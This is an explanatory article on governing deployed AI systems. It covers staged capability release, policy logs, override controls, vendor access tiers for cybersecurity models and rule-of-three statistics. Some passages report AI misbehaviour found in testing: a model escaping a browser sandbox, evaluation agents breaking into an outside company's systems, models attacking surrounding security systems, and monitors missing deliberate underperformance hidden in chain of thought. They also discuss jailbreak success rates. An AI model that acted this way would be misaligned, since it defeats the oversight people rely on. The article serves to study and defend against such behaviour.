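# Operational governance of deployed AI systems: staged capability release, policy logging and emergency override

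## What operational governance covers

Operational governance is the set of rules, records and controls that people apply to an AI system while it is in use. A bank launching an AI assistant for its customers might open it to a few hundred of them at first, record which refund rule the assistant applied in each conversation, and give the duty manager a way to switch it off. These are simple examples of staged release, policy logging and emergency override. The developer, which builds the model, or the deployer, which uses it in a product or organisation, may operate these controls.

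Training adjusts a model's internal numbers so that it tends to behave as its developer wants, but does not guarantee that behavior. An operational control sits outside the model and acts on a particular request or action, regardless of the model's tendencies. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) draws a similar line between instructing a system and restricting it. An instruction never to email customer data makes such an email less likely. Removing the system's permission to send email prevents it, provided the system cannot write its own code to get around the restriction.

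Testing before release is also a separate activity, though the boundary is less clear. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), comes closest to setting an official one. It dates "post-deployment" from when a system enters at least partial working operation. Tests before that point mostly take place in controlled settings, which cannot reproduce the variety of real use. The same input can also produce different outputs on different runs, and some models have detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently elsewhere. After three workshops and a review of 87 papers, Rao and colleagues found wide agreement that deployed systems should be monitored but little agreement on how. Because their definition includes partial operation, a model that a hundred customers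 are using is already deployed, and a staged release is therefore both a test and a deployment.

Control during use matters most for agents, which are AI systems that take actions through tools, such as sending a payment or editing a file. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a study of 30 widely used products, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) count a system as an agent only if it can work with little oversight, pursue a complex goal, change its surroundings through tools and handle loosely specified tasks. A language model chooses each step as the work proceeds, so the same task can produce a different sequence of actions each time. Kaptein and colleagues point out that a breach may lie in the sequence alone. Reading a confidential database and emailing an outsider can each be harmless, but doing one after the other may amount to a leak. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at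 Runtime* (2026) notes that companies built their permission systems for staff, whom they onboard, and for software services, which they set up in advance. Agents appear without anyone having registered them, so a control that covers only registered agents misses the ones most likely to cause trouble.

Many worthwhile aims cannot be enforced with live controls. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, uses the example of a purchasing agent. Before an order is sent, software can check that the vendor is on an approved list, and it can hold any purchase above €5,000 (Koch's illustrative figure) until a person approves it. Nobody can write a comparable check for whether the agent ranks suppliers fairly, so Koch leaves that to the design of the ranking, periodic audits and human review. The paper reports no experiments, but its rule for sorting aims is sensible. Live controls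 suit harms that software can detect in advance, that a precise rule can describe and that are hard to undo. They also work better when the agent has little access, since an approved-vendor list is far easier to enforce if the agent has only purchasing tools.

### Design patterns and the CSIRO catalogue

Software engineers customarily record reusable solutions as design patterns. A design pattern addresses a problem that comes up often in a given context, and its description sets out the context, the problem, the solution, the benefits and the drawbacks. A revolving door, for example, could be described as a design pattern. The context is a busy entrance in a cold city, and the problem is that heat escapes every time the door opens. The solution is a door whose wings always seal the gap. The benefit is lower heating bills, and the drawback is that wheelchair users need another way in.

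The main attempt to collect such patterns for AI is the *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) searched five scholarly databases and the first ten pages of Google results for practical solutions, leaving out work that offered only high-level principles. They kept 205 academic items and 69 items of grey literature, meaning material that companies, governments and other practitioners publish outside academic journals. They counted each company once, so thirteen Microsoft tools made a single item. From all this material they drew governance patterns for regulators and managers, process patterns for the teams that build a system, and product patterns that go into the system itself.

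The review shows that people have proposed these solutions, and in many cases built them, but it does not measure how well they work. Lu and colleagues were still planning to validate the catalogue in industrial projects when they published it. Their search closed at the end of July 2022, four months before the release of ChatGPT, so the examples lean towards self-driving cars and robots. CSIRO has since produced a separate catalogue for agents, which is linked from its *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* site. Three entries in the original catalogue are close to the controls described here: phased deployment, the "ethical black box" and the "AI mode switcher".

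### Staged release

Staged release means giving a model or capability more users, functions or autonomy in stages, with a test or approval, called a gate, before each one. The trial run is an older, familiar form of this practice, as when a railway operates a new line for weeks without passengers.

In the catalogue, phased deployment is one strategy within CSIRO's broader entry, *Continuous Deployment for RAI* (responsible AI). Operators release a new version to a subgroup of users while keeping the old one running, so they can quickly switch people back if something goes wrong. The entry also covers automating decisions gradually, as trust grows and where the stakes allow. Its listed drawbacks are that frequent releases make changes harder to track and that a large system is already hard to monitor.

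Operational governance uses tools from ordinary software. One is the feature flag, a setting that turns a function on or off for chosen users without anyone installing new software. The program already contains the code for both the old and the new behaviour, and it checks the flag to determine which to run. *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)* (Hodgson, 2017) describes an imaginary games team that turns on a new algorithm for a random 1% of players, compares them with the other 99%, and only then turns it on for everyone.

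A canary release sends a small share of real traffic to a new version before everyone gets it. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter from its engineers' handbook on running large services, gives the example of a faulty version that fails on 20% of requests and receives 5% of the traffic. The failure rate across the whole service is then 0.20 × 0.05, or 1%. This limits the damage but makes the fault hard to see in the overall failure rate, so engineers have to compare the two versions separately. Google's example relies on error codes, which a server returns when a request fails, but bad advice from an AI system doesn't produce one.

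### Policies and the policy log

In operational governance, a "policy" is a written and versioned rule on what a system may do. The word has another meaning in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards and its policy is the learned behaviour itself, meaning what it does in each situation. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on robots, uses the word both ways. A robot's learned policy might propose swinging an arm to the left while a written policy forbids the movement because someone is standing there.

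Versioning lets people manage rules as carefully as program code. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) recommends stating policies declaratively, as rules kept apart from the agent's program, so that security teams can review and test a change before it takes effect. A policy decision is the result of applying a policy to one request or action. In *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), the possible decisions are allow, deny and approve, where "approve" means that the action waits for approval. An allowed action runs only after the system has carried out any obligations attached to the decision. If the system cannot complete a mandatory obligation, the outcome is "failed" and the action does not run.

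A policy decision may also depend on a safety classifier, a separate AI system that checks requests or outputs and can block them or send them to another model. Unlike a spending limit, which gives the same result every time, a classifier makes a trained judgement about content and can be wrong. It may also lack context. Kaptein and colleagues note that a content filter can detect a social security number in an email but not that the agent had just read restricted files about a deal.

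The policy log records which policy version the system selected for each request or action, what it decided and why. The idea comes from the flight recorder, which the catalogue explicitly uses as a model. The "ethical black box" of the 2023 paper, now CSIRO's *RAI Black Box*, continuously records sensor data, internal state, decisions, the behaviour of both system and operator, and the effects, with times and locations. CSIRO lists privacy as the drawback, since the recorder may collect sensitive data.

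A policy log needs to record the rule in force at the time. Suppose an agent pays a €6,000 invoice without asking anyone. A recording of its behaviour will show the payment, but investigators also need the policy version to find out whether the agent got past the €5,000 limit or a manager had raised the limit that morning. These are different faults, for which different people are responsible.

### Emergency override

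An override is a human or automatic intervention that replaces, pauses, reverses or stops what a system is doing. The idea comes from the red emergency stop button on factory machines. Qin and colleagues note that safety standards for industrial and service robots already call for emergency stops and human override.

The matching entry, CSIRO's *AI Mode Switcher*, lets a user or operator turn the AI component on and off while the rest of the system keeps running. CSIRO compares it to a kill switch, which immediately disables a function or a whole system, but the entry also covers less drastic measures. An expert can approve or overrule individual decisions, a fallback can return the system to its earlier state, and a built-in guard can restrict the AI component to suitable conditions. The examples come from transport. Tesla drivers can override the driver-assistance features, safety drivers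 can take over from Waymo's automated system, and an attendant on Baidu's minibus can take manual control by braking.

CSIRO lists two drawbacks. Constant switching can disrupt a system that works in near real time, and performance depends heavily on the parts that are not AI. The second probably matters more outside transport. A car still has a steering wheel when the automation is off, but a firm that has handed its invoices to an agent needs to have kept people who can process them.

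### The controls in combination

*Feature Gates* (mgamea, 2025), a design document from the software company GitLab, describes a plan to run all three controls for ordinary software from one system. GitLab had more than 700 active feature flags, which staff operated by hand through a chat application. Under the new design, a feature might go to 5% of users while monitoring tools track its health. If a measure crosses its threshold, the system automatically withdraws the feature and logs what it did. An engineer on call can also use a kill switch. If a program can reach neither the flag service nor a saved setting, the feature stays off. Engineers call this failing closed, as opposed to failing open, where the control lets the action through. The document is a plan, so it gives no results.

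For agents, *VeriWeave Govern* (2026) proposes introducing the policy checker itself in stages. The checker first logs actions without blocking any. It then computes decisions without enforcing them, and reviewers examine where these differ from existing practice. Enforcement starts with the few well-understood kinds of action and widens later. The paper warns that a policy that refers too many harmless cases to people will lead teams to bypass the check or approve cases mechanically.

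Qin and colleagues tested a combined layer over 1,000 randomised trials, all in simulation. It stopped 96.2% of unauthorised actions, but simpler methods that only checked actions beforehand did equally well. The combined layer's advantage was that it kept monitoring during a task, which cut the rate of unsafe continuation from 100% to 22.2% when conditions drifted partway through.

Most organisations that run AI systems probably combine the three controls in some form, though the public evidence is too thin to say how thoroughly. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries in their index of agents, but a company may well have controls it does not describe. People disagree more about which control to rely on when money and attention are short, and whether each works under real conditions. They also disagree about who should hold the controls: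 the developer, the deployer, a public authority or, as supporters of open release prefer, no central party.

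## The case for unlocking capabilities in stages

Tests before release cannot reproduce the variety of real use, so some of a model's faults appear only once people are using it, when they can do harm. Supporters of staged release conclude that a developer should start with limited exposure and increase it only as evidence from the previous stage comes in.

Supporters also argue that if a model is very good at finding security flaws, giving it to defenders first lets them repair their systems before attackers get the same tool. This reason would hold even if the developer understood the model perfectly. It also means the next stage should wait until defenders have had time to make repairs, even if the model's own record is clean. Companies tend to give both reasons at once, which makes it hard to tell why they delayed a particular release.

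### From GPT-2 to structured access

The practice goes back at least to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI built it in four sizes, measured in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It released the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, immediately, followed by the 355 million version in May, the 774 million version in August and the full 1.5 billion version in November.

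*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that OpenAI feared people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. Larger models tend to write more coherently, so each version previewed the risks of the next. The pauses between releases also gave researchers time to work on detecting machine-written text, and the public time to grow more suspicious of what it read.

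OpenAI spent the nine months gathering evidence. It gave four research groups early access, including one at Cornell University that studied how easily generated text fools people and one at the Middlebury Institute that studied how extremists might use it. OpenAI's staff also watched online forums with a history of organising disinformation. They found some discussion of misusing GPT-2, which they attributed to press coverage, but no sign that the people discussing it had the skill to do it. Solaiman and colleagues concede that governments and other well-resourced groups are much harder to observe. OpenAI therefore had the least evidence about the groups they considered most likely to have both the means and the motive.

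OpenAI could also decide whether to release the next version of GPT-2, but it could not withdraw earlier versions because anyone could download them. Students had meanwhile published a similar model, and Solaiman and colleagues accepted that withholding the largest version would not stop a determined person from reproducing it.

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, later set out six levels of access. The first is a fully closed system, which only the developer can use. The next three are gradual release, hosted access through a website or app, and access through an API, which lets other software send requests to the model. The last two are downloadable models and fully open systems, whose training data and code are also public. Outsiders can study a more open system more thoroughly, but the developer has less control over its use. A company that keeps a model on its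 own servers can watch for risky behaviour, limit how fast people use it and revoke their access. Solaiman also warns that deciding who gets access gives the company power, and supporters of open release press this objection much harder.

Structured access, an approach associated with the researcher Toby Shevlane, falls in the middle of this range. People use the model through a controlled interface and never receive a copy. Solaiman notes that this allows research, keeps use traceable and makes modified versions unlikely. It fixes the main weakness of the GPT-2 release, provided the model does not leak. In 2022 Stability AI began releasing its image generator Stable Diffusion through hosted access, and the model's weights, the file that holds its parameters, leaked 12 days later.

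### What a developer can stage

A developer or deployer can widen access by admitting more users, opening more functions, letting the system do more without approval, or sending it more traffic. A hospital introducing an AI assistant for its pharmacists might begin with six volunteers. The assistant could look up drug interactions but not draft prescriptions, a pharmacist would confirm every answer, and only queries from the weekday morning shift would reach it.

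These limits guard against different dangers. Releasing a capability to a small share of traffic limits the harm from accidents but does little to prevent misuse. A criminal among the first 1% of users has the whole capability, and may need it only once. To prevent misuse, the developer has to restrict who can use the capability or what it can do, which is why the cybersecurity programmes described below vet users instead of picking them at random.

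It is usually wise to expand one thing at a time. If the hospital adds prescriptions and fifty new users in the same week and errors rise, it will not know which change caused them.

Companies sometimes stage a release for reasons unrelated to safety. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it included the model in subscriptions for two weeks and planned to charge extra afterwards, because it could not predict demand and had limited computing capacity. To outsiders, such a stage can look much like a safety measure.

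### One gate, step by step

Suppose a travel company has built an agent to decide the 60,000 refund requests it receives each month. The company starts with shadow running, in which the agent drafts a decision on each real request, but staff still make the decisions and customers never see the drafts. The company then compares the agent's decisions with those of its staff. This costs little and can reveal obvious faults, but it cannot show how customers would respond to the agent or how people would try to trick it, because the drafts don't affect any refunds.

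The next stage is limited exposure. The agent decides 5% of requests, about 3,000 a month, and can pay out at most €100 on each. Staff handle the rest, which gives the company a comparison group.

Before this stage begins, the company writes down its exit criteria, the results that would justify moving on. It might require that no refund goes to the wrong person in 3,000 decisions, that staff rechecking a random sample overturn no more than one decision in a hundred, and that complaints are no more common than among customers served by staff. If managers set these numbers after seeing the results, they will be tempted to choose ones the system has already met.

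Once the agent meets the criteria, nothing changes for a holding period, because some errors surface late. A customer may not notice a missing refund until the next card statement, and the agent may not yet have operated over a holiday weekend, when requests look different. Any change to the model, its instructions or its tools restarts the holding period, since the clean record is for the old version. Companies update their systems often, so this is probably the rule they are most tempted to drop.

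At the end of the stage, someone decides whether to promote or demote the agent. Promotion might raise the limit to €300 or the share of requests to 20%. Demotion would send the agent back to shadow running and should need much less evidence than promotion. A single refund paid to a fraudster may be enough, because pausing a pilot for a week does little harm.

### What a clean record proves

Exit criteria often include a run of trials without failure. It's possible to calculate how much such a run shows. Let *p* be the chance of failure in each trial, and suppose the trials are independent. The chance of *n* clean trials in a row is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

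(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, and statisticians call the shortcut the rule of three.

The refund agent's 3,000 decisions without a failure are therefore consistent with a failure rate as high as 0.1%. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but 3,000 decisions are too few to establish that. If the agent handled all 60,000 monthly requests, a 0.1% rate would mean about 60 wrong refunds a month. A system that takes a million actions a day could have the same trial record and fail 1,000 times a day. Lowering the bound to one failure a day for that system would take 3 million actions without a failure. A single failure during the trial raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of trials.

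The same arithmetic supports taking small steps. Suppose a system takes *N* actions a day for *D* days without failing, and the operator then multiplies the traffic by *g*. The bound on the failure rate is 3/(*N* × *D*), so the new stage should produce at most *g* × *N* × 3/(*N* × *D*), or 3*g*/*D*, failures a day. *N* cancels out, so this limit depends only on the size of the step and the length of the trial. Going straight from a small pilot to all users therefore loses most of the protection that the pilot gave. After 30 days without a failure, the limit is about one failure a day for a tenfold increase in traffic and about a hundred for a thousandfold increase.

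The criteria for unlocking a capability also have to be fixed in advance. A system that fails once in 1,000 actions has about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 without a failure. If the team explains away each failure and restarts the count, the system is more likely than not to complete 3,000 actions without a failure by the fourteenth attempt.

This method can miss rare failures. A fault that occurs once in ten million actions would probably not appear in 3 million trials. The bound also covers only how often failures occur, not how severe they are, and one deleted patient database may matter more than a thousand wrong refunds.

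The bound assumes that failures are independent, so it is too low when they are correlated. Suppose the 3,000 clean actions came from 100 conversations of 30 actions each. If the agent's mistakes come from misunderstanding the customer at the start, all 30 actions succeed or fail together, and the company has effectively run 100 trials. The bound is then 3%, thirty times higher. Copies of a model also share its weaknesses, so a change in a bank's statement format that might confuse one clerk could confuse every copy of the agent on the same morning.

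The calculation hardly applies to adversaries. It assumes that future requests will resemble past ones, but an attacker searches for a request that makes the system fail, then repeats it and perhaps shares it. Someone who knows about a weakness may be able to exploit it nearly every time, even if ordinary users hit it only once in a million requests. Limiting a trial to trusted users weakens the evidence further, because it leaves out the people most likely to attack. Developers therefore rely on red-teaming, in which they have people or other AI systems try to break the safeguards.

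### OpenAI's tiers for cybersecurity

Security specialists and criminals often ask a model for the same thing, such as a working exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. A bank can use the exploit to test whether its fix works, but a thief can use it to break in. OpenAI addresses this with Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that checks who is making the request.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows what each level of access unlocked that May, using a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. With ordinary access, GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit and offered harmless help, such as a scanner for affected versions. For an approved user, the same model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to try it on, but refused to run the exploit against a live target. GPT-5.5-Cyber, to which access was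 more restricted, did run it and took over a test service. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less, and did not expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

The programme, now called Daybreak Access, has two tiers, Blue and Red. Blue is for defensive work such as reviewing code, analysing malicious software and checking fixes. Red adds authorised attacks, including penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a system with its owner's consent. By late November 2026 the tiers unlocked the following.

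| Model | Without approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

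An individual who wants Blue needs a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key, a small device that proves who is signing in. Red is open only to approved organisations. A contract does not guarantee access to either tier, and customers may not share their access or build it into products for others. OpenAI keeps the reduced safeguards off until an approved user turns them on. With earlier models, API requests that did not specify a tier used the highest one the account had, but starting with GPT-6.1 Terra, they get standard safeguards. The change is sensible because a security firm's staff do plenty of work unrelated to exploits.

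### The delayed release of GPT-6 Astra

The newer models in the second row of the table have a stricter gate because of what OpenAI found when it tested GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) that Astra was its first model to meet the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. A model meets this threshold if it can find unknown flaws and turn them into working attacks on many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a goal. In one assessment, Astra escaped a hardened browser's sandbox, which is meant to contain malicious pages, and ran commands on the computer itself.

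OpenAI had by then spent several weeks delaying parts of Astra's development and release, after agents running one of its cybersecurity evaluations broke into the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and held back certain larger training runs for longer while it tightened isolation and monitoring. It restarted the largest of these runs on 28 August. OpenAI imposed these delays before any customer had access, which makes sense when a model can do damage from inside the developer's network.

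The evidence for release came mostly from tests. Against a set of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in twelve still got past the model's own training, so OpenAI added separate classifiers and monitored risky accounts more closely. Another test gave models very hard tasks and tempted them to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked them in 56% of trials and Astra in none. This is a large improvement, but by the same rule of three, zero attacks in 100 trials would still be consistent with a true rate as high as 3%.

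OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a system now monitors all of the model's tool use outside the company. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may have to review the action before it continues. A task running through the API stops instead. OpenAI has thus made Astra widely available while limiting what the model can do unsupervised.

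The same overview reports that the monitors did not catch Astra when OpenAI instructed it to underperform on tests deliberately. The monitors partly read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, and Astra controls that text better than GPT-5.6 Sol does. A model that underperformed without being told to could hide a capability and pass a gate it should fail. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions overall, so the finding concerns what the model can do more than what it tends to do.

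The rollout of Astra's security functions has been confusing. On 1 September, OpenAI planned to start with a small group of testers and then extend access through Daybreak Blue. By late November, Red customers, whom the plan had not mentioned, were getting fewer refusals from Astra. Blue customers still had standard safeguards, though OpenAI said it was working on reducing refusals for them too. Until then, a Blue customer who wanted fewer refusals had to switch to another model, such as GPT-6 Sol. Giving the strongest model to the narrowest group makes some sense, but a security team that planned its work around the September announcement would have planned wrongly.

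### One model under two names: Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic staged its release by giving different users the same model with different safeguards. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to Project Glasswing, a group of security specialists and providers of critical software. It hoped to offer similar capabilities to everyone once its safeguards were strong enough to prevent misuse. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners. The two share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has the cybersecurity safeguards lifted.

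Fable 5 runs alongside safety classifiers that detect requests related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (training a competing model on another model's answers). When a classifier detects one, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice. Anthropic reported at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, but it affected some users far more than others. Most requests about biology and chemistry went to the weaker model, so a biologist could hardly have used Fable 5 for work.

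The notice matters for both trust and staging. At first, Anthropic silently weakened its answers to people who wanted help training frontier language models. As Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* recounts, critics objected that nobody could trust a model that became less intelligent without notice, and Anthropic switched to a visible fallback. The critics were right. Hidden restrictions also make staging harder, because users can't report a mistaken restriction that they can't see, and the developer loses the evidence it needs to narrow the restriction later.

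For cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories. It prohibits work that mostly helps attackers, such as writing ransomware. It also blocks "high-risk dual use", such as penetration testing and exploit development, until it has better ways to limit access to people it can trust. "Low-risk dual use" includes finding flaws that other tools can already find, and many of these requests get through. The fourth category is benign work such as debugging, which the classifiers are not meant to block. When it comes to finding flaws, Anthropic tries to block only what other widely available models cannot do, so it will probably permit more of Fable 5's ability as rival models improve.

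A classifier cannot judge every request correctly, so Anthropic adds a safety margin by blocking any request that does not look clearly safe. This deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless so that dangerous ones are less likely to get through. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the margin also protects against some jailbreaks, because a trick that moves the boundary slightly may unlock only harmless requests in the margin while dangerous ones stay blocked. Anthropic made Fable 5's margin much larger than any earlier model's, knowing that it would frustrate users.

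Testers in an external bug bounty, which pays people for finding weaknesses, spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a range of harmful behaviour. By the rule of three, that result is still consistent with a rate of up to about one success every 333 hours, and real attackers may be more skilled and more numerous than the testers. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short initial test. Anthropic thinks that preventing universal jailbreaks completely is probably impossible. It aims to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone uses them widely, and it keeps all traffic on these models for 30 days to spot attacks spread over many requests.

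Anthropic can also lift each safeguard separately. Its planned programme for biologists removes the biology and chemistry restrictions but keeps the cybersecurity ones, so a drug researcher does not also gain the ability to write exploits. This seems better than a single set of trust levels for all capabilities, which would give people capabilities they have no use for.

Restrictions have both tightened and loosened since launch. A US export order forced a suspension in June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks one reported jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms in routine coding. Anthropic later narrowed the biology classifier so that it sends far fewer harmless requests to a weaker model. Mythos 5 remained restricted. It returned first to a set of government-approved US organisations, while Anthropic was still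 negotiating access for its other partners. In its announcements, Anthropic explains why each restriction exists but, like OpenAI with its tiers, does not name a measurable result that would lift it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a restriction was relaxed because the evidence met a standard or because customers complained.

### Google's restriction of Gemini 4 Argon

Google took the most conventional approach of the three, opening one model to successively larger groups. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced a model for coding, office work and cyber defence on 30 September 2026, and said it would be "rolling out soon". At first only vetted security experts could use it. Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, wrote that releasing such capabilities safely "requires a phased approach" (quoted in Hürriyet Daily News, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*,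 2026). Google also voluntarily gave the US government early access, and planned to collect testers' feedback before releasing the model more widely.

The first users came from the Fairwind Program. Google had set it up for government agencies, cybersecurity partners and selected cloud customers, according to its *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* lists the conditions. Google checks each organisation's background, including its security history. Members may give the programme's specialised cybersecurity model only to their internal security teams, must track which employees use it and may not resell access. They may use it to simulate attacks and take malicious software apart, but only for defence or academic research. Google presents the programme as a head start for defenders, so its purpose is at least as much to buy time as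 to gather evidence.

The head start on Argon itself was short. About two weeks after the announcement, Google opened the model to developers and businesses that pay for its API. Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app* reported that subscribers to Google's AI Pro and Ultra plans also got it, in the Gemini app and in Search. Pro costs $20 a month in the United States. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* noted that free users still had no access in mid-October, and that Google had always intended paying customers to be among the first to get it.

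Two weeks is enough to catch faults that show up in ordinary use, but it gives a hospital or a telephone company very little time to find and repair its own weaknesses. Solaiman estimated that serious research on a system's social effects takes at least weeks and sometimes years. The second stage also changed how people got access. Fairwind admits people based on their background and purpose, but a subscription requires only $20, which a criminal can easily pay. After that, protection against misuse depended mainly on the model itself, which Google had designed to refuse requests that could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

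## The case for logging every policy decision

Staged release gives an organisation many rules to apply. One customer may get fewer refusals than another, and a refund agent may be allowed to pay out up to €100 this month and €300 the next. When something goes wrong, investigators need to know whether the system applied the right rule to a given request. Supporters of policy logging argue that the system should record which rule it applied at the time of each request or action, because this is often impossible to work out later.

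### What a transcript leaves out

Many companies keep transcripts of the prompts people send to their AI systems and the answers they receive. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, warns of a "transcript trap", in which a company mistakes these for an audit trail. Its example is an internal assistant that answers an employee's question about executive pay correctly, using data the employee had no right to see. The transcript contains the question and answer but doesn't show what the assistant retrieved, whether anything checked the employee's access, or whether someone had bypassed the check.

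The transcript would be the same whether the fault lay with whoever wrote the rule, with engineers who never connected the check to the assistant, or with a director who waived the rule for a demonstration and forgot to restore it.

Without a policy log, the company could sometimes piece the story together from file-server logs, old versions of the rules and emails. But Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) point out in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* that in many organisations this information is scattered across tracking tools, configuration files and email threads, which makes a reliable timeline hard to assemble.

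Logging every decision, not just refusals, also helps operators find requests that were never checked. If the system logs only refusals, neither a request that passed the check nor one that skipped it leaves an entry. If it logs every decision, operators can notice when a request has none, provided another system also counts the requests.

### From proposed action to written record

When the agent tries to pay a €6,000 invoice at a company with a €5,000 limit, the model first writes a structured request to pay that amount to a named printing firm. A separate program, the policy checker, intercepts the request before it reaches the bank.

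*Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* notes that a policy check inside the agent's own process can fail along with the agent. A network rule is too coarse, because letting the agent reach the payments service does not restrict which payments it makes. The checker needs the amount and recipient of each payment, and the agent must have no way to reach the bank except through the checker.

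The checker then selects the current versions of the policies that apply to this agent and this type of action, and evaluates the request against them. In Kaptein and colleagues' proposed scheme, the checker can let the action through, block it and end the task, or steer the agent. Steering might mean pausing until a manager approves the payment, or adding a reminder to the agent's instructions and letting it try again. The checker enforces its decision and writes the record.

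The company also needs to know that the agent did what the checker authorised. *Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions* (2026) proposes two linked records for this. It is one contributor's draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, and has not been adopted as a standard. Both records use a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a message that changes if any part of the message changes. Before the request goes out, the system records a hash of exactly what it authorised, and afterwards it records a hash of what it sent. If €6,000 became €60,000 in between, the hashes would differ.

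Kaptein and colleagues insist that a policy be deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same decision. An auditor can then rerun an old decision and see whether the result matches. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) extends this to outsiders, who could check the signatures on the facts behind a decision and then re-evaluate the policy themselves. This works well for a spending limit, but a safety classifier is harder to rerun because the company may have since retrained or retired it. The log should therefore at least include the classifier's version and score.

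### Checking first or reviewing afterwards

If a company has people or software review an agent's logs each evening instead of intercepting its actions, the review comes too late to stop the actions it covers. *Five Primitives* calls an authorisation decision that comes after the action a report, not a control. If the agent has emailed a client list to a competitor, a reviewer can find out quickly but can't retrieve the email.

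Checking actions before they run delays every one of them, and if the checker fails closed, an outage in it stops the agent too. The checker can also use only what has happened so far, while a person reviewing the log later can see how the whole task turned out and spend an hour on a difficult case. Checking first is also sometimes impossible. Kaptein and colleagues note that a company renting an agent from an outside service may receive logs but have no way to intercept actions.

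For a company that does control its agent, it makes sense to check payments and outgoing emails first and leave edits to a shared draft, which anyone can undo, for later review. The reviewers will probably also find cases that the rules missed, and the company can write new rules for them.

### Rules that depend on earlier steps

A breach made up of individually harmless steps can also involve more than one agent. Kaptein and colleagues describe a financial firm that keeps its advisers, who know about pending deals, apart from its traders. The advisers' agent is allowed to read deal files and, generally, to hand work to the traders' agent. But once it has read a deal file, handing over work could pass on information from that file.

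The checker therefore needs a memory. Some tasks run to thousands of steps, and rereading them all before each action would be slow, so Kaptein and colleagues have the checker keep a few running values. These might include the highest sensitivity of any data the agent has read, whether a person has given approval, and the number of steps so far. For rules that span several agents, it keeps some values for the whole organisation.

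A rule can also return a score between 0 and 1. One of their examples divides the sensitivity of the most sensitive data the agent has read by the maximum on the scale, and applies the result to any action that sends data outside the company. On a scale of 0 to 4, an agent that has read a level 3 file scores 0.75 for an external email and 0 for an internal one. If π₁, π₂ and so on are the scores from the separate rules, the checker combines them as

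*v* = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

If each score were the true chance of breaking that rule, and the rules were independent, *v* would be the chance of breaking at least one. Three rules that each score 0.3 give 1 − 0.7³, or about 0.66. A checker that blocks everything above 0.5 would block this action, although each rule's score is well below 0.5.

Rules are often not independent. Three of them may react to the same confidential file, in which case the formula counts it three times. Kaptein and colleagues also concede that nobody has yet calibrated such scores against real violations, and the product they describe treats the scores as ratings of severity. This makes a detailed log more important, because someone investigating a complaint would struggle to interpret an entry that contains only "blocked, 0.66". They need the score from each rule and the running values at the time of the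 decision.

### What a record contains

Here is what a policy log might hold for the invoice.

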